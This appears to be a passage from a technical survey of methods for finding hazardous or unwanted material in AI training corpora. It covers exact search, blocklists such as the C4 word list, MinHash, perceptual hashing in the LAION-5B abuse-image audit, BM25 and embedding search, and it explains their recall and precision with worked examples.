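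Parallel fetching would narrow the gap, but one Aho-Corasick scan will probably still work better than an index for removing every document that contains any of a thousand fairly common terms. An index is better for rare strings and for an auditor who runs one query after another. Adding new material to an index shouldn't be very difficult. Both systems divide a corpus into parts and add up the counts, so each month's logs could have their own index.

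### What an exact search guarantees

A correct exact search returns every item that contains the query string as stored, however large the collection. All the methods above return the same items, so a faster or smaller index improves neither recall nor precision. Recall is certain to be complete only under the string reading, because under the other three it depends on how people wrote the hazardous items.

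Infini-gram finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. According to its documentation, a query for "a" counts the word "a", not the letter. Similarly, a query for "pot" will not normally find the end of "teapot". Infini-gram mini works on characters, so it does not have this limit, but it is case-sensitive.

Queries that join two strings with AND have a weaker guarantee. By default, the public infini-gram service finds two strings only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If either string has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines a random sample of them. The documentation warns that a query such as "birds AND oil" may return zero for this reason, although a large web corpus surely has pages about oil spills and seabirds. The service marks such counts as approximate, and an auditor who overlooks the mark could report that a corpus is clean when it isn't. People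 who install infini-gram's Python package on their own machines can raise these limits as far as their hardware allows. Xu and colleagues consider AND queries impractical with the FM-index, because the program would first have to locate every match.

### How a search for "teapot" misses teapots

Suppose an auditor searches for the word "teapot" and wants every page about teapots.

| Cause of the miss | Text in the corpus | Partial remedy |
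|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "tea-pot", "taepot" | Add the likely variants to the query |
| Inflection | "teapots" | Search for part of the word, or reduce words to a common stem |
| Tokenization | "(teapot", where the bracket may change how the word divides into tokens | Search characters, not tokens |
| Text extraction | "tea-" at the end of one line and "pot" on the next | Rejoin broken words before searching |
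| Translation | "Teekanne", "théière" | Translate the query into each language |
| Paraphrase | "the thing you brew it in" | None |

Some of these misses depend on the tool. A character search for "teapot" finds "teapots" because the longer word contains the shorter one, but matching against a list of whole words does not. Neither method finds "knives" when the search term is "knife".

Exact matching can miss words that were garbled when a document was converted to text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that Google Patents contributed more text than any other site to the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a web corpus that Google researchers made to train the T5 model. Many of the patents are scans of paper documents that software converted to text, with misspelt and missing words, and some older foreign ones were then machine-translated. Exact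 matching can also fail on logs, because many programs write accented letters as codes. For example, "théière" appears in the file as `th\u00e9i\u00e8re`, so a search of the raw file for the French word finds nothing.

Long search strings miss more copies than short ones. If each word in a copy has an independent chance e of differing from the query, an n-word string matches with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 2%, a five-word string matches 90% of copies, a 20-word string 67% and a 50-word string 36%.

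Dodge and colleagues found this pattern when they searched C4 for the reference answers from five tests of text generation, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found 10% to 25% of the answers when most were single sentences, but only 2% to 4% when the answers ran to several sentences. The fragility of exact matching is probably not the only reason, since two people are also more likely to write the same short sentence by coincidence than the same longer passage.

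Exact matching misses fewer passages if searchers normalise the text and the query in the same way, by converting both to lowercase with plain hyphens and a single code for each accented letter. Approximate matching also tolerates small differences. But a paraphrase may share no distinctive words with the original, and no list of variants will catch it reliably.

### How precise is an exact match?

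Exact matching has high precision for long random strings. If the 9 terabytes of the January 2025 crawl were random lowercase letters, a given six-letter string would appear about 29,000 times by chance, while a given 16-letter string would almost certainly not appear. Someone who searches a corpus for a random 40-character password can therefore be confident that any match is that password.

Ordinary language repeats itself more than random letters do, so a string has to be distinctive as well as long. Xu and colleagues searched training corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. One question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", has 28 characters, far too many for a chance match among random letters. It still appeared in an unrelated dialogue, because it is a question people ask in everyday conversation.

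Such cases were rare, however. Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the question as present if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the corpus. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to check each match from about 850 characters of text around the question's rarest string. It classified between 1% and 3% of the matches as false, depending on the corpus. These figures are approximate because they rely on a model's reading of short excerpts, but precision was clearly high.

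Precision was high when a passage only had to contain the question. If it must also give the correct answer, as someone worried about cheating might require, precision for the same matches falls to 85% for one large filtered corpus, 77% for the Pile and 64% for the January 2025 crawl. A search for hazardous instructions has the same weakness, since a news report can contain a distinctive sentence from the instructions but omit the rest.

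Searches for common words have far lower precision. Suppose every page on mending teapots contains the word "crack", and so does one in 50 other pages, on subjects such as pavements and jokes. If one page in 10,000 is about mending teapots, a search for "crack" has 100% recall and 0.5% precision.

### Designing a blocklist

A blocklist combines many strings, most of them less distinctive than a whole sentence, in the hope that each hazardous document contains at least one. The designer can start from terms that experts suggest, or compare labelled hazardous documents with harmless ones. The useful measure of each term is the ratio r/f from the odds formula, which is the share of hazardous documents that contain the term divided by the share of harmless ones that do. "Lacquer" may appear in fewer teapot-mending pages than "crack" and still be the better term, because it is much rarer on other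 pages.

A string index can put an upper limit on the share of documents a term would flag. For example, infini-gram counts 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, a corpus of 931 million documents. Even if every occurrence were in a different document, the term would flag at most about 0.25% of the corpus. A filter designer can check a thousand candidate terms this way in under a minute, before filtering anything.

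Terms also overlap in the hazardous documents they match. Once "lacquer" is on the list, adding "clamp" finds new hazardous documents only where no other listed term appears. False alarms overlap less, because a harmless document rarely contains several of the terms. As a list grows, it therefore tends to gain false alarms faster than correct matches.

One remedy is to require two different terms. Suppose that "teapot" occurs in 90% of hazardous documents and one in 1,000 harmless ones, while "lacquer" occurs in 80% of hazardous documents and one in 2,000 harmless ones. The prevalence is again one in 10,000. Flagging every document with "teapot" gives a recall of 90% and a precision of about 8%. If the two words occur independently within each group, 72% of hazardous documents and one in two million harmless ones contain both. Requiring both words therefore lowers recall to 72% and raises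 precision to about 99%.

The 99% is too high because related words tend to appear together. An antiques catalogue that mentions teapots, for example, is much more likely than other pages to mention lacquer. If one harmless document in 50,000 contains both words, precision is 78%, which is still much better than 8%, but the searcher loses a fifth of the hits.

Both rules ignore document length, so they are more likely to flag long documents by mistake. If a listed term appears harmlessly once per 100,000 words on average, a 500-word page has a 0.5% chance of containing it, while a 100,000-word book has a 63% chance. Density scoring divides the number of listed words in a document by the document's length and flags the document if the result exceeds a threshold. The next table uses a list of "teapot", "crack", "lacquer" and "clamp", and a threshold of 10 listed words per 1,000.

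| Document | Length in words | Listed words | One term | Two different terms | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on mending teapots | 300 | 15 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Forum reply recommending lacquer for the repair | 40 | 1 | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| Ceramics textbook with one page of instructions | 100,000 | 60 | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Novel with several tea parties and a cracked cup | 100,000 | 20 | False alarm | False alarm | Correct rejection |
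| Shop listing for a new teapot | 20 | 1 | False alarm | Correct rejection | False alarm |

Scoring by density avoids flagging the novel but also misses the textbook, because hundreds of harmless pages dilute its one dangerous page. Scoring each stretch of, for example, 500 words separately and using the highest score would catch the textbook, but a long document would again have more chances to cause a false alarm.

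### What the C4 word list removed

The best-documented blocklist in AI training is the one used to build C4, a dataset drawn from an April 2019 web crawl. The filter, meant to remove offensive language, discarded every page that contained even one word on the list. The list was originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. It includes "sex", a word that also appears on census forms and in biology papers.

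Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, or by about 8%, but cut the number of tokens by 21%. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against roughly 430 for those that stayed. A rule that removes a document for a single listed word would produce such a difference, because longer documents are more likely to contain one, although offensive pages may also be longer for other reasons.

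The researchers took a random 100,000 of the removed documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The 31% only approximates the list's precision, because the makers of C4 also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, and a group's general subject doesn't show whether each page in it belonged in the corpus. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone meant to remove most of the medical and legal pages.

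Documents containing words for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those containing words for other identities. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list was right about most of this small sample, but its errors affected lesbian and gay people in particular.

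The differences between dialects were greater. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category.

These rates are uncertain. The dialect model was trained on 60 million tweets and may misclassify web pages, and the audit does not report how many of the removed pages in each dialect were offensive. Still, Dodge and colleagues point out that some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group use them among themselves, and matching against a word list cannot distinguish those uses from others.

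An overall false positive rate would not show these effects. Only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 are in African American English, which implies that the list removed roughly 185,000 such documents out of 30 million removals. That is too few to change the average much, but it was two-fifths of the corpus's documents in that dialect before filtering. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to do poorly on text by and about the affected groups. They also note that hateful text often contains no listed word, and they advise against using blocklists at all to build web corpora.

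Some later projects applied exact matching to something other than the words on the page. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content filter for a corpus built from the web crawl of November and December 2021. The filter checks web addresses against a list for restricting internet access in schools, which has about 3.7 million entries under "adult". People and automated programs contribute to the list, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

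Matching against a list of web addresses works in any language and can't flag a document because of its dialect. It misses new sites, and its usefulness depends on whether the unwanted material has its own sites, as pornography mostly does. A paper on making a pathogen more dangerous may be on the same journal's site as thousands of harmless papers, so finding it requires searching the text. EleutherAI used a word list for its biology filter, but in the multi-stage version, flagged documents went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove them.

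## Approximate matching of copies and variants

An exact search for "fill the crack with lacquer" misses a copy in which somebody typed "laquer". Approximate matching finds altered copies of an item the searcher already has, such as a page with a few words changed or a photograph saved at a smaller size. Finding new items of the same kind is a different task. If a developer searched for copies of the biology papers that Li and colleagues collected as hazardous examples, approximate matching would probably find reposts and badly scanned versions. It would miss another laboratory's paper on the same subject, because that paper would share few sentences with any of them.

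Edit distance measures the difference between two strings as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. For example, "laquer" is one insertion away from "lacquer". Programs that search by edit distance handle typing errors well, but they have to read through the text for every query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) classes them as too slow for a trillion tokens.

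### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A method that works on larger collections cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. "Fill the crack with lacquer and wait a week" has nine words and therefore seven three-word shingles, from "fill the crack" to "wait a week". If a copy has "resin" instead of "lacquer", the three shingles containing that word change and the other four stay the same. Jaccard similarity compares the two sets:

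Jaccard similarity = shingles in both texts / shingles in either text

Here the similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. One changed word has a large effect on such a short text. A 300-word leaflet has 298 three-word shingles, and ten scattered changes still leave a similarity of 0.82. With five-word shingles, the same ten changes lower it to 0.71, because each change alters five shingles instead of three. The advantage of longer shingles is that unrelated texts seldom share one by chance.

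### MinHash and banding

A large corpus contains far too many pairs of documents to compare shingle by shingle. Andrei Broder published a shortcut, MinHash, in 1997:

1. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document.
3. It repeats this with 99 other hash functions, so that a signature of 100 numbers represents each document.

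This works because every shingle that occurs in either document has the same chance of receiving the smallest number, and the two documents have the same minimum exactly when that shingle occurs in both. The chance that their minimums match is therefore their Jaccard similarity, which is 40% for the lacquer and resin sentences. The share of the 100 numbers that match estimates this similarity, with a standard error of 0.04 if the true value is 0.8.

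Signatures make each comparison cheap, and banding avoids most of the comparisons. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers (rows) and compares two documents only if they agree on every row of at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree on one row with probability s and on a whole band with probability s^r. They fail to agree on a given band with probability 1 − s^r, and on all of them with probability (1 − s^r)^b. So the chance that the program compares them is:

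match probability = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 rows, a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 0.8⁵ = 0.328 chance of agreeing on any one band and a 99.96% chance of agreeing on at least one. The table compares this with two other ways to divide the same 100 numbers.

| Similarity of the pair | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 | 50 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 67.9% | over 99.99% |
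| 0.5 | 47.0% | 1.0% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.006% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.0000001% | 39.5% |

The choice of bands works like a threshold. Suppose a searcher is looking for copies of one leaflet, and all 400 million documents in a corpus have a similarity of 0.1 to it. Twenty bands of 5 would produce about 80,000 candidates, which could quickly be ruled out by a full comparison of the shingles. Fifty bands of 2 would produce 158 million. Ten bands of 10 would produce almost none, but would also miss a third of the copies with a similarity of 0.8, which the full comparison would then never examine.

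### Where Jaccard similarity misleads

A search with high recall for similar pairs can still miss true copies, because some have a low similarity to the original. If someone pastes a 100-word paragraph of instructions, unchanged, into a 10,000-word page, the paragraph supplies 98 of the page's 9,998 shingles. The similarity is then about 0.01, and the search will almost certainly miss the copy. To find it, the searcher can cut pages into overlapping passages of about the paragraph's length, or measure containment, the share of the known item's shingles that occur in the page, which is 100% here. The benchmark search by Xu and colleagues was a containment test of this kind.

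Many transcripts in logs start with the same long instructions to the model, which can make otherwise different transcripts look like near copies. If two transcripts share 5,000 words of instructions and then have 500 different words each, their similarity is about 0.83, even though everything the model did was different. The searcher needs to remove the shared instructions before comparing the transcripts.

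No choice of bands helps with a translation or a thorough paraphrase, which may have no shingles in common with the original.

### Similar words inside a phrase search

SoftMatcha 2 goes some way towards paraphrase by letting similar words stand in for one another. It starts from a suffix array, the sorted index that infini-gram uses for exact search, and adds a list of numbers for each word, such that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The similarity of a phrase to the query depends on the similarities c₁, c₂ and so on of its words to the corresponding words of the query:

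similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The phrase similarity is close to the lowest word similarity, but the other words reduce it slightly. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", word similarities of 0.63 and 0.85 give a phrase similarity of 0.62. An extra or missing word also lowers the score, but only a little if the word carries little information, as with "the".

If each word in a ten-word query had 20 acceptable substitutes, there would be trillions of possible phrases, too many to look up one by one. SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrases word by word and drops every beginning that does not occur in the corpus. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first finds acceptable substitutes for "olympics", then extends only those that are in the corpus. In tests, each added word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 with this and two related shortcuts, compared with 5.2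 without them. If that growth held over ten words, the shortcuts would reduce the number of lookups more than a thousandfold.

Yoneda and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus. The index took 54 hours to build and fills 21.6 terabytes, about three times the size of the text. Ninety-five per cent of test queries took less than 0.28 seconds, but each query returned at most the 20 best-matching phrases, and about nine queries in ten reached that limit. A searcher who wanted every acceptable phrase would have to raise the limit and would probably wait longer.

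An exact search can miss most of the relevant text because of a small difference in wording. "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in the corpus, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. Approximate matching can find such variants, but it can also return phrases with different meanings, because words used in similar contexts do not always mean similar things. "Olympics silver medalist" has a similarity score of 84.8%, higher than the 82.0% for "olympic gold medallist", so a threshold that includes the British spelling also includes the wrong medal. In a recipe, one such substitution could change whether the instructions are hazardous.

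The researchers also searched the corpus for questions from seven benchmarks. They cut each question into ten-token strings and flagged it if at least 80% of the strings had a match in the corpus with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 of the 2,564 questions, and the soft search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. In 18 of these, the wording differed slightly, for example by a comma or a missing "in". The other 11 appeared in the corpus as the same problem with different numbers. One, about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, appears with 139 and 19 instead, followed by the solution.

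If all 338 were correct, exact search found 92% of the 367 questions that the two methods found together. Simple normalisation would presumably have caught some of the 18 as well. But 92% is an upper limit on the recall of exact search, because neither method would find a question rewritten from scratch. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Someone worried about cheating would count the 11 problems with new numbers, but someone looking for copies might not.

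### Hashes for images

Resizing or recompressing an image changes the bytes of its file, so images have no useful equivalent of a shingle. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, reduces a file to a short code. Identical files always share a code, and different files almost never do by accident. But changing one pixel produces an unrelated code.

A perceptual hash is a short code for an image that changes little when the picture does. The program typically shrinks the image to a fixed size, may convert it to greyscale, and then records features such as the differences in brightness between neighbouring areas. The best-known perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, produces 1,152 bits. The program treats the codes as lists of numbers x and y and measures the distance between them:

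distance = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Two images match if this distance is below a threshold. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used a test set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, at least 4,629 of which should have matched another photograph in the set.

| Distance threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

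Earlier studies reported less than 1% missed matches in this range and no false matches. Some of the difference is probably due to the definition of a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted separate photographs of the same person in a very close pose as matches, although these are not strictly copies, so 24.1% probably overstates how often PhotoDNA misses a resized or recompressed image.

The false matches are also hard to compare with the error rate of at most one in 50 billion given in a 2023 European Commission report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that estimate to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how it was made. They compared all possible pairs of their photographs, about 20.5 billion, and found one false match at a threshold of 150. If the one in 50 billion also refers to pairs, the two results are fairly close.

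But even that error rate could cause many false alarms, because a scanner compares each image with every image on a list. With a list of a million known images and one false match in 50 billion comparisons, about one image in 50,000 would match wrongly, or 100,000 in a dataset of five billion. The true number depends heavily on the images. In the same experiments, photographs without people produced no false matches.

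### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known search of this kind examined LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION assembled it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that it contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

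According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used the scores of LAION's own safety classifier to select links to images that were probably "not safe for work". The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that he examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset. He sent the selected links to PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully view such images, validated the matches. He then used embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar images close together) to search for the nearest neighbours of each match, and also compared cryptographic hashes.

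MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of LAION-5B. PhotoDNA first matched 27 images. A search for their nearest neighbours returned 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. This raised the number of matches from 27 to 115, though the 88 were copies of 43 different images. About one in 22 of the online candidates was a match, whereas validated images made up about one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B as a whole.

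The audit found 3,226 suspected instances across the dataset, and outside organisations validated 1,008. The other 2,218 are not necessarily false alarms, because Thiel's team could not legally look at the images and nobody could retrieve those that had gone offline. The audit calls its total a significant undercount for three reasons. The classifier gave some abusive images low scores, so they never reached PhotoDNA. Images that had disappeared from the web could not be hashed, and the industry's hash lists were incomplete. The incomplete lists also limited the check of the 88 neighbours, because PhotoDNA could confirm a neighbour only if it was on a list. However, Thiel also reports many candidates that were not on the lists and that outside parties later verified.

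### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) obtained 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and 3,114 from Thiel. It already had cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images from early 2023, stored to detect tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links and check images that had since gone offline.

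The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links, fewer than the total of 2,861, presumably because some matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse images known to its partners, and argues that the figure refutes claims of many thousands.

The first claim is reasonable for links that still work, since many of the 2,236 links were probably dead. The second is much weaker, because LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which would not match a resized or recompressed copy of a listed image, or any image that was not on a list. The figure of 2,236 is therefore closer to a lower bound on the number of abusive images that had entered the dataset.

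In addition to using the lists, LAION removed every image that its safety classifier scored above 0.95 and whose caption a keyword filter found suspicious. This took out about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset, which is roughly 29,000 for each link that matched a hash. LAION justifies the threshold by saying that no match had scored lower than 0.95, but according to its own log, 92 samples from Thiel did. The classifier filter alone would have left those in, which is a good reason to use both methods.

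### Amazon's million reports

Amazon set a loose threshold, in contrast to LAION's strict matching. In 2025 it scanned web data for known abuse images before training its models, removed the matches, and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon.

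Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they contained almost no information about where the images came from or whether they were still online. NCMEC therefore could not have the images taken down, and the police could not look for offenders or for children in danger. Other companies had sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail for NCMEC to pass on.

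Amazon replied that it did not have the details because of how it obtained the data. It also said that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives. Readers could easily overlook that warning. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, assumed that every report was of a known abuse image.

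Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that by April its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and confirmed 4,376. Precision was 0.4%, although this rests on Amazon's own review. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports, gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them, and added filters to reduce false alarms.

The false positive rate was nevertheless low. Amazon's transparency report says that it scanned "billions" of items. Even if that means only two billion, the scan flagged fewer than one in 1,800 harmless items. Known abuse images are so rare that even this low rate made 99.6% of the flags wrong.

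For cleaning a corpus, the million false alarms did Amazon almost no harm, but the gain in recall is unproven. That gain depends on how many of the 4,376 confirmed images a stricter threshold would have missed, and neither the letter nor the transparency report gives that number.

NCMEC's complaint is about using the same flags to report images rather than to remove them. Investigators need reports that are accurate and give them a lead to follow, and most of Amazon's were neither accurate nor useful as leads. The web addresses that Amazon later supplied suggest that its reports could have been better from the start, at least for some images. A company can remove everything above a loose threshold and still have people check the matches before it reports them. Amazon's review did roughly this, but months late.

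### The limit set by the list

However loose the threshold, a hash search can reliably find only copies of images that are already on the list. Its recall is the product of two shares:

recall = share of instances whose originals are on the list × share of those that the matcher finds

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 photographs of teapot mending, of which 4,000 are copies of listed photographs. A matcher that finds 95% of those copies has a recall of 38% for the whole subject, and a perfect matcher would reach only 40%. Tests of PhotoDNA measure the share of copies it finds. The share of a subject's images that are copies of listed ones is usually unknown, because nobody has counted the images that no organisation has yet identified.

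LAION's results show how much the first share can vary between lists. The British list had 2.2 million hashes and matched 18 links, so a team with only this list would have removed less than 1% of the 2,236 and could truthfully have reported removing every match. Lists also go out of date. LAION's were current as of July 2024, so images that the organisations identified later could still be in the cleaned dataset. Comparing a newer list with the stored hashes takes little work, but it finds more only if somebody has since discovered more images by other means.

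## Ranked retrieval by words and by meaning

Hash lists and near-copy searches start from an item that somebody has already found. A searcher who has no such item can describe the subject in a query, such as "mend teapot", and use ranked matching. An exact search returns every item that contains the string, but a ranked search returns only the k items that match best, where the searcher or the software chooses k. If k is 1,000, the list of results looks much the same whether the collection holds 1,000 relevant items or a million.

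The first section's worked example had 40,000 hazardous documents among 400 million. If k is 1,000 and every result is correct, the search has found 2.5% of them. No ranking method can do better, because

recall ≤ k / number of instances

For 95% recall, the searcher would have to go through at least 38,000 results, and many more if harmless documents were mixed in. The searcher also doesn't know that there are 40,000 instances, and so can't tell from the list where to stop. Stopping when the results turn harmless could miss a group of instances with different wording further down.

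### BM25

BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the standard formula for ranking by words. It adds up a score for each query word:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length. N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so the inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for rare words. k₁ and b are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75.

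Suppose a collection has a million documents with an average length of ten words. "Teapot" occurs in 1,000 of them and "mend" in 10,000, which gives IDFs of 6.91 and 4.61. Two ten-word documents then score as follows for the query "mend teapot":

| | "Mend the teapot with lacquer and let the teapot dry" | "Teapot sale: blue teapot, red teapot, green teapot, free delivery" |
|---|---|---|
| "mend" | 4.6 | 0 |
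| "teapot" | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Total | 14.1 | 11.7 |

The shop notice mentions teapots twice as often, but its score for that word is only 23% higher because each repetition adds less than the last. The first document ranks higher because it contains both words.

If the same ten words were part of a 100-word page, the page would score only 3.7 and rank below the shop notice. Like density scoring, BM25 therefore scores a textbook with one dangerous page too low, and the remedy is again to split long documents into passages. "Seal the cracked pot you brew with" scores zero because it contains neither query word.

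### The FineWeb-2 index

Altemir Marinas and colleagues used BM25 to rank the results from their index of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. They indexed a version already filtered for the Swiss AI project that planned to train on it. The indexed text included 634 gigabytes of German, 515 of French, 329 of Italian and 0.1 of Swiss German. Indexing the German text took about eight hours, and merging the pieces took another six. The four finished indexes take up about 910 gigabytes, 0.6 times the size of the source files.

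The researchers searched each index for terms from a published dictionary of slurs and other abusive language. The table gives the averages per term for the two German-language indexes.

| Query type | What it matches | Time, German | Hits, German | Hits, Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | At least one query word, in any form with the same stem | 0.19 s | 7,755 | 210 |
| Phrase | The words in order, with gaps if the searcher allows them | 0.09 s | 7,590 | 21 |
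| Exact term | A single word as written | 0.18 s | 5,290 | 15 |
| Fuzzy | Words within one or two typing errors | 3.46 s | 8,637 | 520 |
| Boolean | Combinations of words with AND or OR | 0.08 s | 7,755 | 210 |

Fuzzy queries exceed the two-second limit that the project's abstract gives for all searches. The researchers promise semantic search in their introduction, but all the query types they describe compare words, stems or spellings, not embeddings. They describe only English stemming rules in detail. If they applied those rules to German, a search for "Teekanne" would miss the plural "Teekannen".

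The hit counts are probably too low. The German corpus is about 5,600 times the size of the Swiss German one but has only 37 times as many any-word hits per term. Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 by default, and the averages for the three large indexes are all either just below that limit or a large fraction of it. The technical report does not say whether the team raised the limit. If the team did not, the figures show that most of the terms are common in the corpus but not how common they are.

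The top results were often harmless. For a rude German phrase meaning "shut up", they included a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. The team also searched part of an English corpus for the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They print four results for pages matching any of the query's words, and three of these reject the claim, because a page that refutes a claim uses the same words as a page that makes it.

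A score threshold is not a reliable substitute for k either. The same page scored 28.4 for a single term in an any-word query and exactly twice that for the same term in a Boolean query. A threshold chosen for one type of query would be wrong for the other.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues took random passages from the Swiss German text and searched for them word for word. The index found 98.7% of single words, all passages of 10 and 100 words, and 99.5% of 300-word passages. This is a useful test of whether the index works. They did not measure recall for harmful content, which would have required labelled pages, so the results don't show how many abusive pages the dictionary's terms would miss.

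### Embedding search

Searching by meaning can find the page about the cracked pot you brew with. A model converts each text into an embedding of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The search program converts the query in the same way and ranks items by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If "mend a teapot" were (0.6, 0.8), the page about the cracked pot (0.8, 0.6) and a football report (0.8, −0.6), the query's similarity to the page would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its similarity to the football report would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every item gets a similarity score for every query, so the program can always fill all k places, even if the collection contains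 no instances.

Comparing a query with every item is slow in a large collection. Most systems therefore use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which compares the query with only a small part of the collection. One common design sorts the embeddings into, for example, 1,000 clusters and searches the ten whose centres are closest to the query. A page on mending teapots might fall into a cluster about pottery glazes. If that cluster is the eleventh closest, the system never compares the page with the query, however similar they are. Searching more clusters finds more of these pages but takes longer.

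*VecDBLens* (2026) separates the two kinds of loss by running an exact search over the embeddings and comparing the approximate index with it. The exact search sets an upper limit for each embedding model, and an index can't systematically recover relevant items that the model has placed far from the query. Database makers often report the "recall" of an index, meaning the share of the true nearest neighbours that it returns. If 600 of a query's 1,000 nearest neighbours are hazardous documents and the index returns 90% of the neighbours, it will find about 540 hazardous documents, which is 1.4% of the 40,000.

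When there are only a few queries, a search can avoid the loss from the index by comparing them with every document. Embeddings of 1,024 numbers each for 400 million documents take up about 1.6 terabytes. At the disk speed in Xu and colleagues' tests, a program could read them all and compare each with hundreds of queries in about 23 minutes, if its processors kept up. A developer filtering a corpus can easily wait that long, but someone running one query after another probably can't.

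### Words or meaning?

The FineWeb-2 project is the only one discussed here that searched for harmful content, and it did not test embeddings. Evidence on whether searching by words or by embeddings finds more comes from studies of other subjects, such as poetry and questions about everyday facts. Many of these studies use "recall" to mean the share of queries that find at least one correct item. That share can be 100% even when most correct items remain unfound.

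A query's wording has a large effect on retrieval. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of classical Arabic poems. Each query had one target poem, and the search succeeded if that poem was among the first five results.

| Queries | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that quote at least three consecutive words | 100% | 86% |
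| 164 on the same collection without such a quotation | 62% | 65% |
| 258 abstract descriptions, on the other collection | 39% | 75% |

The researchers then added half a verse from the target poem to each of the 164 queries. BM25 rose to 100%, while the embedding model gained 13 to 23 points, depending on which half-verse they added. This is good evidence that the wording made the difference, since the poems and the rest of each query stayed the same. But the researchers wrote the queries themselves, and real users may mix quotation and description differently.

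They also ran 200 queries that named only a theme, which is closer to searching for unknown hazardous documents. A language model rated BM25's results the worst of the ten systems' on both collections, and human raters who checked a sample also preferred the results of the embedding model they were shown.

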